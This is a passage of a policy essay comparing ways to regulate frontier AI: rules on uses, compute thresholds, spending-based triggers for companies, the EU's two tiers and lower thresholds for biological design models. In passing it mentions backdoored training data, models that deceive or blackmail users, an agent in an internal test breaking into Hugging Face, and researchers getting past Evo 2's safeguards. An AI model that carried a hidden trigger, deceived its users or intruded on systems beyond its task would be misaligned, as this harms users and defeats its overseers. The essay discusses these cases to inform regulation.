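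Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did not consider whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that "smaller, specialized models" could prove as dangerous as the covered ones, or more so, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

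Newsom's complaint about basic functions is hard to reconcile with the bill. He described its duties as falling on developers and on companies that supply computing power for training, so a restaurant that used a covered model to write its menu would not have had to file anything.

His other two complaints call for different laws. If a loan-scoring system is dangerous because of the decisions it makes, legislators can regulate lending decisions. To address a small model that is dangerous because it can design poisons, as the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn did, they need a rule that covers small models. A rule about high-risk deployment would do little to stop a poisoner, who is unlikely to declare such a deployment.

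At the time, Newsom seemed to favour regulating how AI is used. According to Fortune (2024), he asked for a future bill that would cover only AI deployed in high-risk settings, and he proposed that a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, develop new safeguards. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

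Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but lighter duties. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described the yearly recommendations for updating the law as a way to keep it responsive. That autumn he also signed or vetoed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as companion chatbots and automated decisions, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). California now has a compute tier alongside rules for particular uses. His 2024 warning about small specialised models applies equally to SB 53, because they remain outside the tier.

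### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for regulating uses often slide between three claims:

1. The same model can be safe in one setting and harmful in another.
2. A weak model in a sensitive role can do more harm than a strong model in a trivial one.
3. The law should therefore apply only to uses.

The first two are true, but the third doesn't follow from them. The table gives invented figures for the harm that two models might do in a year.

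| | Writing menus | Deciding on loans | Helping to attack hospital networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | $0 | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Strong model | $0 | $3 million | $200 million |

Each model's harm varies with its setting, and the weak model does more harm in lending than the strong one does in a restaurant, as the two claims require. A regulator who looked only at the restaurant and lending settings would see no reason to single out the strong model, which makes fewer mistakes with loans. In the last column, though, replacing the weak model with the strong one adds $199.9 million of harm, and the user is a criminal who will ignore any rule about proper use.

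The third claim follows from the first two only if the people who use a system can prevent its harms at least as cheaply and reliably as the people who built it. That is plausible for lending, because a bank knows its applicants, holds their data and can hear their appeals. It is false when the user wants to do harm or cannot see the defect. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves invoke the "least cost avoider" principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, and that will sometimes be the developer.

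A motorcycle with bad brakes hurts nobody while it stands in a garage, but governments set brake standards for manufacturers as well as speed limits for riders. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe similarly argued that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that excluding either doesn't help.

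### Harms that rules on uses would miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would rather regulate large developers as companies, point out that some faults enter a model during training. Someone might plant malicious text in the training data so that a particular trigger makes the model misbehave months later. A law firm that rents access to the model has neither the training records nor the expertise to find the fault, and could well be harmed by it. They make the same argument about a model that learns to deceive or blackmail its users, though they acknowledged in 2025 that researchers disputed whether experiments showing deception were good evidence of how models behave outside the laboratory.

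Other failures could happen at the developer before it has any customers. Legislators could define use to include internal use, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a use-based law could reach a developer that traded on financial markets with its own model. Such a law would be harder to extend to a developer whose poor security let a foreign government steal its training methods, because nobody has used a model at that point.

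Rules on uses also normally rely on a deployer, a business that uses the system and answers to a regulator for it. An open-weight model may have thousands of users who run it on their own machines, and nobody can withdraw it, as a 2026 article in Just Security emphasises. The police can prosecute a user who commits a crime only if they can find that person. Only the developer is certain to be able to test the model before its release.

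Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if several developers can reproduce an ability within months, restricting one open-weight model achieves little, and the money would be better spent on protecting hospitals. This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against testing before release, because hospitals would learn from the results what to prepare for.

### Whether rules on uses are lighter

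Supporters of use-based regulation say that it leaves developers free to experiment, but it can create a lot of work for everyone else, as the Texas bill HB 1709 shows. Rep. Giovanni Capriglione introduced the bill just before Christmas 2024. Fortune (2025) contrasted its main concern, discrimination, with the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 addressed.

The bill, titled the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, applied to "high-risk" systems, which it defined as those that are a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It listed 13 areas of such decisions, including employment, housing, insurance and health care. A bank that used AI to score loan applications would have had to:

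- write a risk management policy before deployment;
- assess the system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification;
- tell customers the system's purpose and the factors behind its decisions;
- explain adverse decisions and let customers appeal against them.

The developer would have had to give the bank a written report on the system's limitations and training data. Fines would have ranged from $50,000 to $100,000 for most violations that a company failed to correct within 30 days.

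Suppose that 20,000 companies each spent $5,000 a year complying with a use-based rule, while ten frontier developers each spent $1 million a year complying with a capability-based one. The use-based rule would be lighter for each company, at 1/200 of the cost per developer, but heavier in total, at $100 million a year compared with $10 million. The two rules also address different harms, since assessing discrimination in lending does nothing to prevent a pandemic.

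Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the burden with a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm affects who sees the ad, and so who gets a chance at the job. They conclude that the business would plausibly have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan, and that the same could conceivably apply to an employer who uses a language model to draft a job description.

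The text of the bill only partly supports this. It exempted small businesses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan mention earlier in their paper, so the advertiser would have to be a larger company. A "substantial factor" also had to be considered in making the decision, be likely to alter the outcome, and weigh more than any other factor. The last condition makes the definition quite narrow, although Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* calls it broad. The wording of a job description would rarely outweigh every other factor in deciding who gets the job.

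The social media algorithm is harder to classify. It is a minor factor in whom the retailer hires but may be the main factor in who sees the advertisement, and the bill covered any decision with a material effect on access to an employment opportunity. A retailer could reply that the platform deployed the algorithm. But another section required platforms to make advertisers agree not to deploy high-risk systems that could expose users to discrimination, which suggests that Capriglione thought of advertisers as possible deployers. The definition of "consumer" also left out people acting in an employment context, which might exclude job applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan overstate the example, but a large retailer would still have needed a lawyer to place a job advertisement with confidence.

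Much of this trouble came from the drafting. Another 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature covered systems specifically intended to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a controlling factor in them, and it excluded systems that perform preparatory tasks. It would almost certainly not have covered the language model that drafts a job description. Capriglione instead dropped the high-risk category when he refiled his bill in March 2025 as the shorter HB 149, according to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. The version that became law bans AI for certain purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material, and creates a programme for testing AI without full regulatory compliance, as Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* explains.

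Even HB 1709 included a rule about what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. It would have forbidden anyone to develop a system "capable of producing" sexual images of children, the same material that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception.

### What a use-based regime would need for catastrophic misuse

An impact assessment like the one Texas considered would not stop someone from spreading a pathogen. A regime that regulated uses would have to control the steps between the model's answer and the harm. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts use AI to try to get past these controls. Such defences work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. But they have to be nearly complete, because if 95% of suppliers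 screen their orders, a patient attacker will look for one of the other 5%.

The equivalent defence against hacking is to find and repair weak software in hospitals, schools and small government agencies before attackers reach it. This would take money and cooperation from many organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government is not known for doing this kind of work well.

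Companies that host models would have to monitor for misuse and report it, as Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2024 for both open and closed models. Monitoring would catch a careless criminal who rents access to a model, but not one who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer.

Defenders would also need advance warning of what new models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams, testers who act as attackers, to find out what the strongest models make possible. They want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer that finds its model is good for hacking and can't fix it is worse off for having looked. A 2026 article in Lawfare similarly urges the US government to hire more technical experts and standardise how it evaluates open-source models. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them in. If the law is to compel developers to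 do so, even a use-based regime needs a rule for which developers and models are covered.

Finally, officials would need legal authority to act on a warning. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared to have abilities relevant to national security, the White House intervened with no specific power to block its release and no set thresholds, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026). Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author and a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A legislature that preferred to regulate uses would still need rules for models that the public has not yet used, setting out who may delay a release, on what evidence and for how long.

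## The case for regulating the developer instead of the model

A legislature could classify companies instead of models or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticised both SB 1047 and the Texas bill, proposed this in 2025. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly trained, general-purpose models counts, so an insurer could spend any amount on claims-processing software and stay outside the law. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration and say that a legislature could count only spending on compute. They estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems at the time.

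The duties would cover the company's conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle how strict the duties should be, partly because they might disagree with each other. The lightest law would require a company to regularly disclose how it trains, tests and internally uses its systems. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Under the strictest, the government would supervise the company as closely as a nuclear power station, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

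A legislature could adopt either the spending trigger or the company-wide duties without the other. For example, it could impose company-wide duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think could be a sensible intermediate step. Some of their arguments support the duties but not the spending trigger.

### Dangers that no single model contains

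Suppose a developer finds a way to train models at a tenth of the usual cost and keeps a description of the method on a poorly secured server. A foreign government copies it and uses it to train dangerous models. A law about how developers handle their models would not have required the developer to secure that server better. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a legislature could hardly list the secrets worth protecting, because the list might tell adversaries what to steal. They have similar worries about an employee who sabotages a safety system and about a company that quietly abolishes the internal body meant to prevent such things.

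Internal use is another gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would cover only systems that a company offers to others and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent was running in an internal test and used an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it.

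Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Even two models can pose a problem if one is a very capable agent with no unpublished knowledge about making pathogens and the other is a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each could pass its own safety test, but neither test would cover what the models could do if an employee connected them. A company-wide assessment would have to consider them together.

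Rules about models also have to define when an altered model counts as a new one. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend their models, and a new report after every small change would be impractical. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything they train, store or deploy, and report big decisions as they arise. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) similarly requires a risk report at least every six months on all the models a developer offers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. But it also requires a separate document for a model that is "materially more capable" than its predecessors, so someone still has to compare one model with another.

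Theft, sabotage and internal use are good reasons for company-wide duties, but those duties don't require a spending trigger. California's SB 53 already covers internal use, although its trigger starts with a compute test. Anthropic's framework, which also uses a compute test, would require security across the whole development environment, including regular tests in which people try to break in and steal algorithmic secrets. Small models are a better argument for a spending trigger, because a developer that trained only small models would escape any compute threshold.

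Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if a law applied only to developers whose models had shown dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid it by not testing for those abilities. A spending trigger would apply whatever the tests found. A compute trigger would too, so this is an argument only against capability triggers.

They also expect the companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models, so legislators would need to revise the law less often. Compute thresholds do seem to need frequent revision. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A $1 billion spending threshold would probably cover the same companies for longer. But if the price of computation halves every 2.1 years, as the research cited by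 Heim and Koessler suggests, a company that spends $900 million a year on chips will buy four times as much computation after 4.2 years and still be exempt. A spending threshold can therefore still identify the biggest companies while the exempt ones become more dangerous.

### Joining compute to money

Most of the American texts use mixed triggers that combine training compute with revenue or spending. The revenue or spending test is usually there to protect small companies. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. The committee recorded that the threshold had risen to $500 million by September 2025, one of several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. New York's otherwise similar act exempts universities to the extent that they do academic research, according to Future of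 Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Other proposals set different thresholds. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from an American advocacy group, would cover developers that have begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute test. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes it as covering organisations that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The company's 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million and set the compute test at 10^25 operations,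 a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

The choice between "and" and "or" matters as much as the sums. Consider four invented companies:

- An efficient laboratory earns $30 million a year, spends $80 million, and has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations.
- An investor-funded laboratory earns $20 million, spends $3 billion on AI research, including $1 billion on training, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
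- A supermarket chain earns $50 billion, none of it from AI, and has spent $60 million on a single experimental model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
- A carmaker earns $100 billion, none of it from AI, and spends $150 million a year training many small models. The largest cost $7 million and took 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Trigger | Efficient laboratory | Investor-funded laboratory | Supermarket chain | Carmaker |
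|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research (the 2025 proposal) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue (California's upper tier) | No | No | Yes | No |
| At least 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training (the advocacy group's blueprint) | No | Yes | No | No |
| At least $100 million a year and $5 million on one model (Michigan's bill) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
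| Over 10^25 operations and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Anthropic's framework) | No | Yes | No | No |

California's upper tier includes the supermarket but excludes the laboratory that spends $3 billion, which seems backwards. The tier uses a revenue test, and a new laboratory can train very capable models for years before it sells much. Spending is the better measure here, although it still misses the efficient laboratory, which meets none of the five triggers.

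Each additional condition that must be met makes a law narrower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, raises the possibility of several thresholds, one for general capability and the others for particular risks, any one of which would be enough. A threshold for hacking ability could then catch the efficient laboratory. But someone would have to test the laboratory's model first, and all five triggers in the table avoid that expense.

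### The small laboratory with an efficient method

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, concluded that generic developer-level thresholds seem "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can develop influential and potentially risky models. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by headcount. A threshold based on the size of the whole business, however, might catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

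The report mainly warns about customary measures, such as headcount, that don't account for the specifics of the AI industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counts only spending on general-purpose AI, so it correctly leaves out the supermarket and the carmaker. But it would miss a company that gets similar results for much less money.

The report does not recommend compute as a replacement either. It says that cost-level measures such as training compute should not be used alone and, like Heim and Koessler, treats compute as a first filter at best. Its general advice is to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to spare start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities. By that standard, California's revenue test is a reasonable way to protect small companies, but it does not measure whether their models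 are safe.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which comments on an earlier version, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) also preferred compute combined with other measures to developer-level thresholds. They argued that the special problems of these models come from the models themselves and not from their creators, who vary considerably. They would protect small companies in other ways, such as requiring them to report but not to run the same tests. A regulator might also lift some duties from a model that had been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk. These tools can spare a start-up most of the cost while keeping the regulator informed about its model.

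Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede the point about small companies, writing that entity-based regulation may not be adequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They still think it would be necessary, because the companies with the strongest models would pose risks of their own, such as more sophisticated deception by AI agents. They admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier, but suggest heavy public investment in protecting infrastructure and, if the number of firms involved is manageable, a second set of company rules. Their argument is a fair defence of special rules for the largest developers, but it doesn't show that those rules should start at $1 billion or that companies below the threshold should have no duties to test.

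### Lost weights and divided companies

Rules for companies are also less effective once a model leaves the company. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion in 2027, publishes its best model's parameters that December, and cuts its spending to $400 million a year after that. Under the sample text, it is still covered in 2028 because of its 2027 spending, but it has no duties in 2029, even though thousands of people may still be running and modifying the model. California's definition covers the developer for longer because it includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, but the heavier duties end if the developer's revenue falls below $500 million.

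The best reply is that most of the useful duties apply before the model leaves the developer's control. A developer can guard the parameters against theft and test a model before deciding to publish it. Once the model is out, a law that regulates models faces much the same difficulty, because nobody can recall the copies. Its one advantage is that it can still apply when a new developer has the model. Arnold and Bernardo think that rules against particular uses or risks may need to cover altered and distilled versions to remain effective. New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage, as Maldonado notes.

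A company that spends $1.8 billion a year could also split into two that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with such tricks. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and hold its owners responsible, and banking regulators treat companies under common control as one. A sudden split would also be conspicuous because there are so few companies at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Trahan's office summarises it, counts a developer's affiliates and looks back over 36 months, so splitting the company or delaying an invoice until January would achieve little.

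Discounts are harder to deal with. A cloud company might supply chips cheaply in return for shares in the developer, which would lower the developer's recorded spending for the same research. Lieu's bill avoids this by valuing the computation at American cloud prices, regardless of what the developer paid. A spending test has to settle other questions too, such as how much of a data centre counts as research if it spends half its time serving customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for needing intricate definitions, but their own trigger would also need several pages of definitions. Accountants have practice with this kind of question, though, and an auditor can check the answers.

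A law must also define which businesses it covers. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and smaller ones to get one from a new authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the proposal does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. The supermarket chain could not tell from the proposal whether one experimental model would make it an AI company.

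### What happened with banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan take their main precedent from finance. They argue that a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, whereas a factory cannot normally make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. They think AI services are more like financial products, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to exploit them. ARI's blueprint draws on banking more directly by proposing a government team modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks.

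American banking law also shows how a size threshold can fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Many regional banks objected that they posed far less danger than the largest Wall Street banks. In 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which raised the main threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion, and in 2019 it chose fairly light ones for most of them.

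Silicon Valley Bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019, which put it above the old threshold but below the new one of $250 billion. Two years later it had about $211 billion, and it never reached the new threshold. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and most of their deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

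That April, the Federal Reserve published its own inquiry, the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*. It blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to handle basic risks. It also found that supervisors had been slow to recognise the problems and to make the bank fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The review concluded that the Federal Reserve's response to the 2018 law, and a shift towards gentler supervision, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023.

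The old threshold would have brought tougher requirements and earlier stress tests, and so more chances to notice the trouble, but these estimates don't prove that it would have saved the bank. Meeting the requirement would not have removed the losses on the bank's bonds, and few banks could survive withdrawals on that scale. The 31 findings also show that covering a company achieves little if nobody makes it act on what supervisors find.

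The bank's growth shows that a company can triple in size while supervisors are still adjusting to its previous size, so Ball and Ramakrishnan are right to count an AI developer's planned spending as well as its past spending. The politics may also be similar. Congress raised the bank threshold fivefold after smaller banks complained, and California raised its proposed revenue threshold fivefold before SB 53 became law.

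The banking analogy is weaker when it comes to harm. A bank's assets roughly limit the damage its failure could do, since a bank with $2 billion cannot lose $200 billion of its customers' money. A developer's spending puts no such limit on what its model could help someone do. In 2023 the government was also able to contain much of the damage by guaranteeing all of the failed bank's deposits. It has no equivalent remedy for a pathogen, so a mistaken exemption could do far more harm in AI than it did in banking.

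### Forty-nine employees

French labour law shows how companies respond to a threshold they can see coming. Once a company has 50 employees, it must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied data on French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found that far more had 49 employees than had 50.

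The economists used this cluster to estimate what the laws cost. In their model, better managers run larger companies, so without the laws the number of companies would decline smoothly as size increased. A manager who would otherwise employ 55 people may stop at 49 to avoid the duties. The more companies do this, and the further they shrink, the more expensive the duties must seem to them. The economists concluded that the laws had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at about 3.4% of GDP if French wages do not fall easily, which was their main assumption, and 1.3% if wages are fully flexible. Workers lost most, large companies lost somewhat less, and small companies gained.

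The size of that loss does not carry over to AI. France had thousands of companies near 50 employees, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold concerns perhaps ten developers, some of which spend many times $1 billion. An AI developer also loses more by staying small. Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year. A developer planning to spend $1.002 billion would cut $3 million from its budget to avoid them. One planning to spend $1.5 billion would have to give up a third of its research, which would help its competitors.

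The incentive to stay below the threshold grows as the threshold falls. The same $5 million cost is 0.5% of spending at $1 billion but 5% at the $100 million in Michigan's bill, where more companies are also likely to be close to the line. Raising the threshold would reduce the French behaviour but exempt more laboratories like DeepSeek. Duties that increase gradually with spending would ease the problem, because no single extra dollar would trigger the whole $5 million cost.

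## The case for duties on weaker and specialised models too

Duties that rise in steps could also cover models that a single threshold leaves out. Some people who accept special rules for the strongest models object that the law requires too little of other models before release. They have made three quite different proposals: light duties for every general-purpose model, lower thresholds for hazardous specialisms such as biology, and bans on training runs far smaller than today's largest.

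### Europe's two layers

The EU AI Act already puts light duties on every general-purpose model. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it gives no way to measure either quality. The European Commission added a compute figure in its July 2025 guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches that figure after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens. The figure is a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thousandth of the American one.

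The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only a guide, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. A model above it can fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model if it does one narrow job, such as transcription, and a versatile model below it can still qualify. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the draft had proposed 10^22. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* reports that the Commission's AI Office then thought benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably.

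| Duty | Every general-purpose model | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
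| Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or learning that the model will meet it | No | Yes |
| Test the model, including by simulated attack, and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | No | Yes |

The lower layer doesn't require developers to check whether their models could help someone make a weapon. The records it does require are still useful to a regulator, because the Commission can move a model into the upper layer even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. If the Commission's scientific panel warns that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is unusually good at hacking, for example, the AI Office can ask for the developer's records, and the Commission can then impose the heavier duties. But somebody has to notice the model first, because its developer doesn't have to notify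 anyone. If the model is open-source, the developer may not have to keep those records either.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it only has to document what it changed. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third, so a company could remove a model's safety training without taking on any of these duties.

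Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports a broader complaint about the upper layer from some scholars, who argue that misinformation, bias and loss of privacy are systemic risks of all general-purpose models, whatever their training compute. The lower layer does little about these harms, since a summary of training data doesn't make a model less biased, and rules on hiring or lending would probably do more.

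### Small models trained on biology

Biological design models provide the best argument for a lower threshold in a particular field. ESM3, made by EvolutionaryScale, predicts the rest of a protein's sequence, shape or function when a scientist enters part of it. Such models help researchers design vaccines and treatments, but could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, distinguishes the danger of biological models from that of chatbots. A chatbot could help more people carry out an attack by explaining laboratory work to those without training, while a biological model could make the worst attack worse. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people could each carry out an attack that would kill 1,000. If each person remains as likely to attack as before, a chatbot that raises their number to 20 doubles the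 expected deaths, while a biological model that lets the original ten kill 100,000 per attack multiplies them by 100.

Training compute doesn't reveal this difference. The largest version of ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American frontier threshold, yet it was among the leading models in its field. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which Hooker criticised, allowed for this by setting a provisional threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models and 10^26 for others. Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, security and safety test results, but the order didn't restrict what they could train. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act has a separate threshold for biology.

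American environmental law similarly sets different thresholds for different kinds of facility. Bommasani and colleagues describe a Clean Air Act programme under which a chemical plant needs a permit if it could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, while most other facilities need one only at 250 tons.

Even a threshold of 10^23 operations may be too high for biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Hopkins gives about the same figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion, and her attribution fits the usual formula. By that formula, one pass through the 771 billion training tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for the smallest version and 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest. The smallest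 would need about 15 passes to reach 10^23, so the threshold would probably miss it while covering the largest. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions only through an online service with safety filters, but anyone can download the smallest, which lacks those safeguards.

In Europe, both layers of the AI Act seem to miss even the large version of ESM3. A model must be general-purpose before it can pose systemic risk under the Act, and the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion. They also exclude models of "physical systems". Yet a recital of the Act mentions lower barriers to weapons development, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. Hopkins suggests that the Commission could treat protein sequences as a language, or accept versatility within biology as generality. Qureshi and colleagues propose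 that the Commission read the Act broadly to designate ESM3 directly, and revise the guidelines. They also consider an amendment that would let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would take longer but makes more sense, because the danger of a specialised model depends little on what else it can do.

Voluntary safety policies can also leave out specialised models. OpenAI's safety framework covers its general-purpose frontier models, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026). As far as the researchers know, OpenAI has not evaluated its protein-engineering model, GPT-4b micro, under that framework.

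### How dangerous the biological models are

Researchers disagree about how much these models add to the danger. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They cite a 2025 paper in which Peppin and colleagues consider current biological tools unlikely to increase real-world risk.

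Helping with only a few steps can matter. If an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of the seven steps, the chance of completing all of them is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. A model that raises the chance at four steps to 60% doubles the total to about 1.6%. If one of the other three steps, such as getting access to a laboratory, has only a 1% chance of success, the model still doubles the total, but only from about 0.016% to 0.032%. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and that their chain combines obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step.

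Ruiz Serra and colleagues, whose study covers 480 biological AI systems, treat the risk as already demonstrated. They cite the 2022 experiment in which MegaSyn proposed poisons, and a later one in which researchers got around the safeguards of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Evo 2 then produced sequences that closely resembled those of dangerous human pathogens, although its developers had withheld some data from training. Both experiments show that a model can produce a worrying design on a computer, but not that an attacker could turn the design into a weapon.

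*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assesses openly released models by how much they give an attacker beyond what published sequences and search tools already provide. By that standard, a copy of a known pathogen's sequence adds little, while a workable design for something new would add much more. The paper recommends that governments concentrate on threats researchers can test, such as help with evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders. It also warns that broad limits would hold back vaccines, diagnostics and outbreak monitoring, which defend against the same danger.

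This evidence justifies asking developers to assess biological models before publishing them, because an assessment is a small burden compared with the harm at stake, but it is too weak to justify banning the models. China already classifies AI in this area by its application. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), China's five-level risk classification puts AI for designing pathogens in the "major" or "especially major" category.

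### Hard limits in proposed treaties

A few proposed international agreements would go much further and forbid training above a fixed amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals from 2025.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 | 10^22, monitoring |
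| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10^25 | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |

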